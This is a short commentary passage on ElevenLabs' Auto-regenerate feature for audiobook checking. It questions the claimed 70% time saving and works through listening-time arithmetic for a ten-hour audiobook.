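Software is taking over some of the checking. Plushcap's *Auto-regenerate is live in Studio*, a summary of an ElevenLabs announcement, describes a feature that automatically finds and replaces faulty audio. It also mentions playback at up to double speed and says that checking time fell by up to 70% for early testers. Double speed alone would save only 50%, so something else must account for the rest, perhaps having fewer faults to fix.

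The 70% figure is a best case. The summary doesn't give the original checking time or the number of takes that testers rejected, so it can't show how much work a whole book requires. An editor who checks every sentence of a ten-hour audiobook needs at least ten hours to listen at normal speed, or five at double speed, plus time for corrections.
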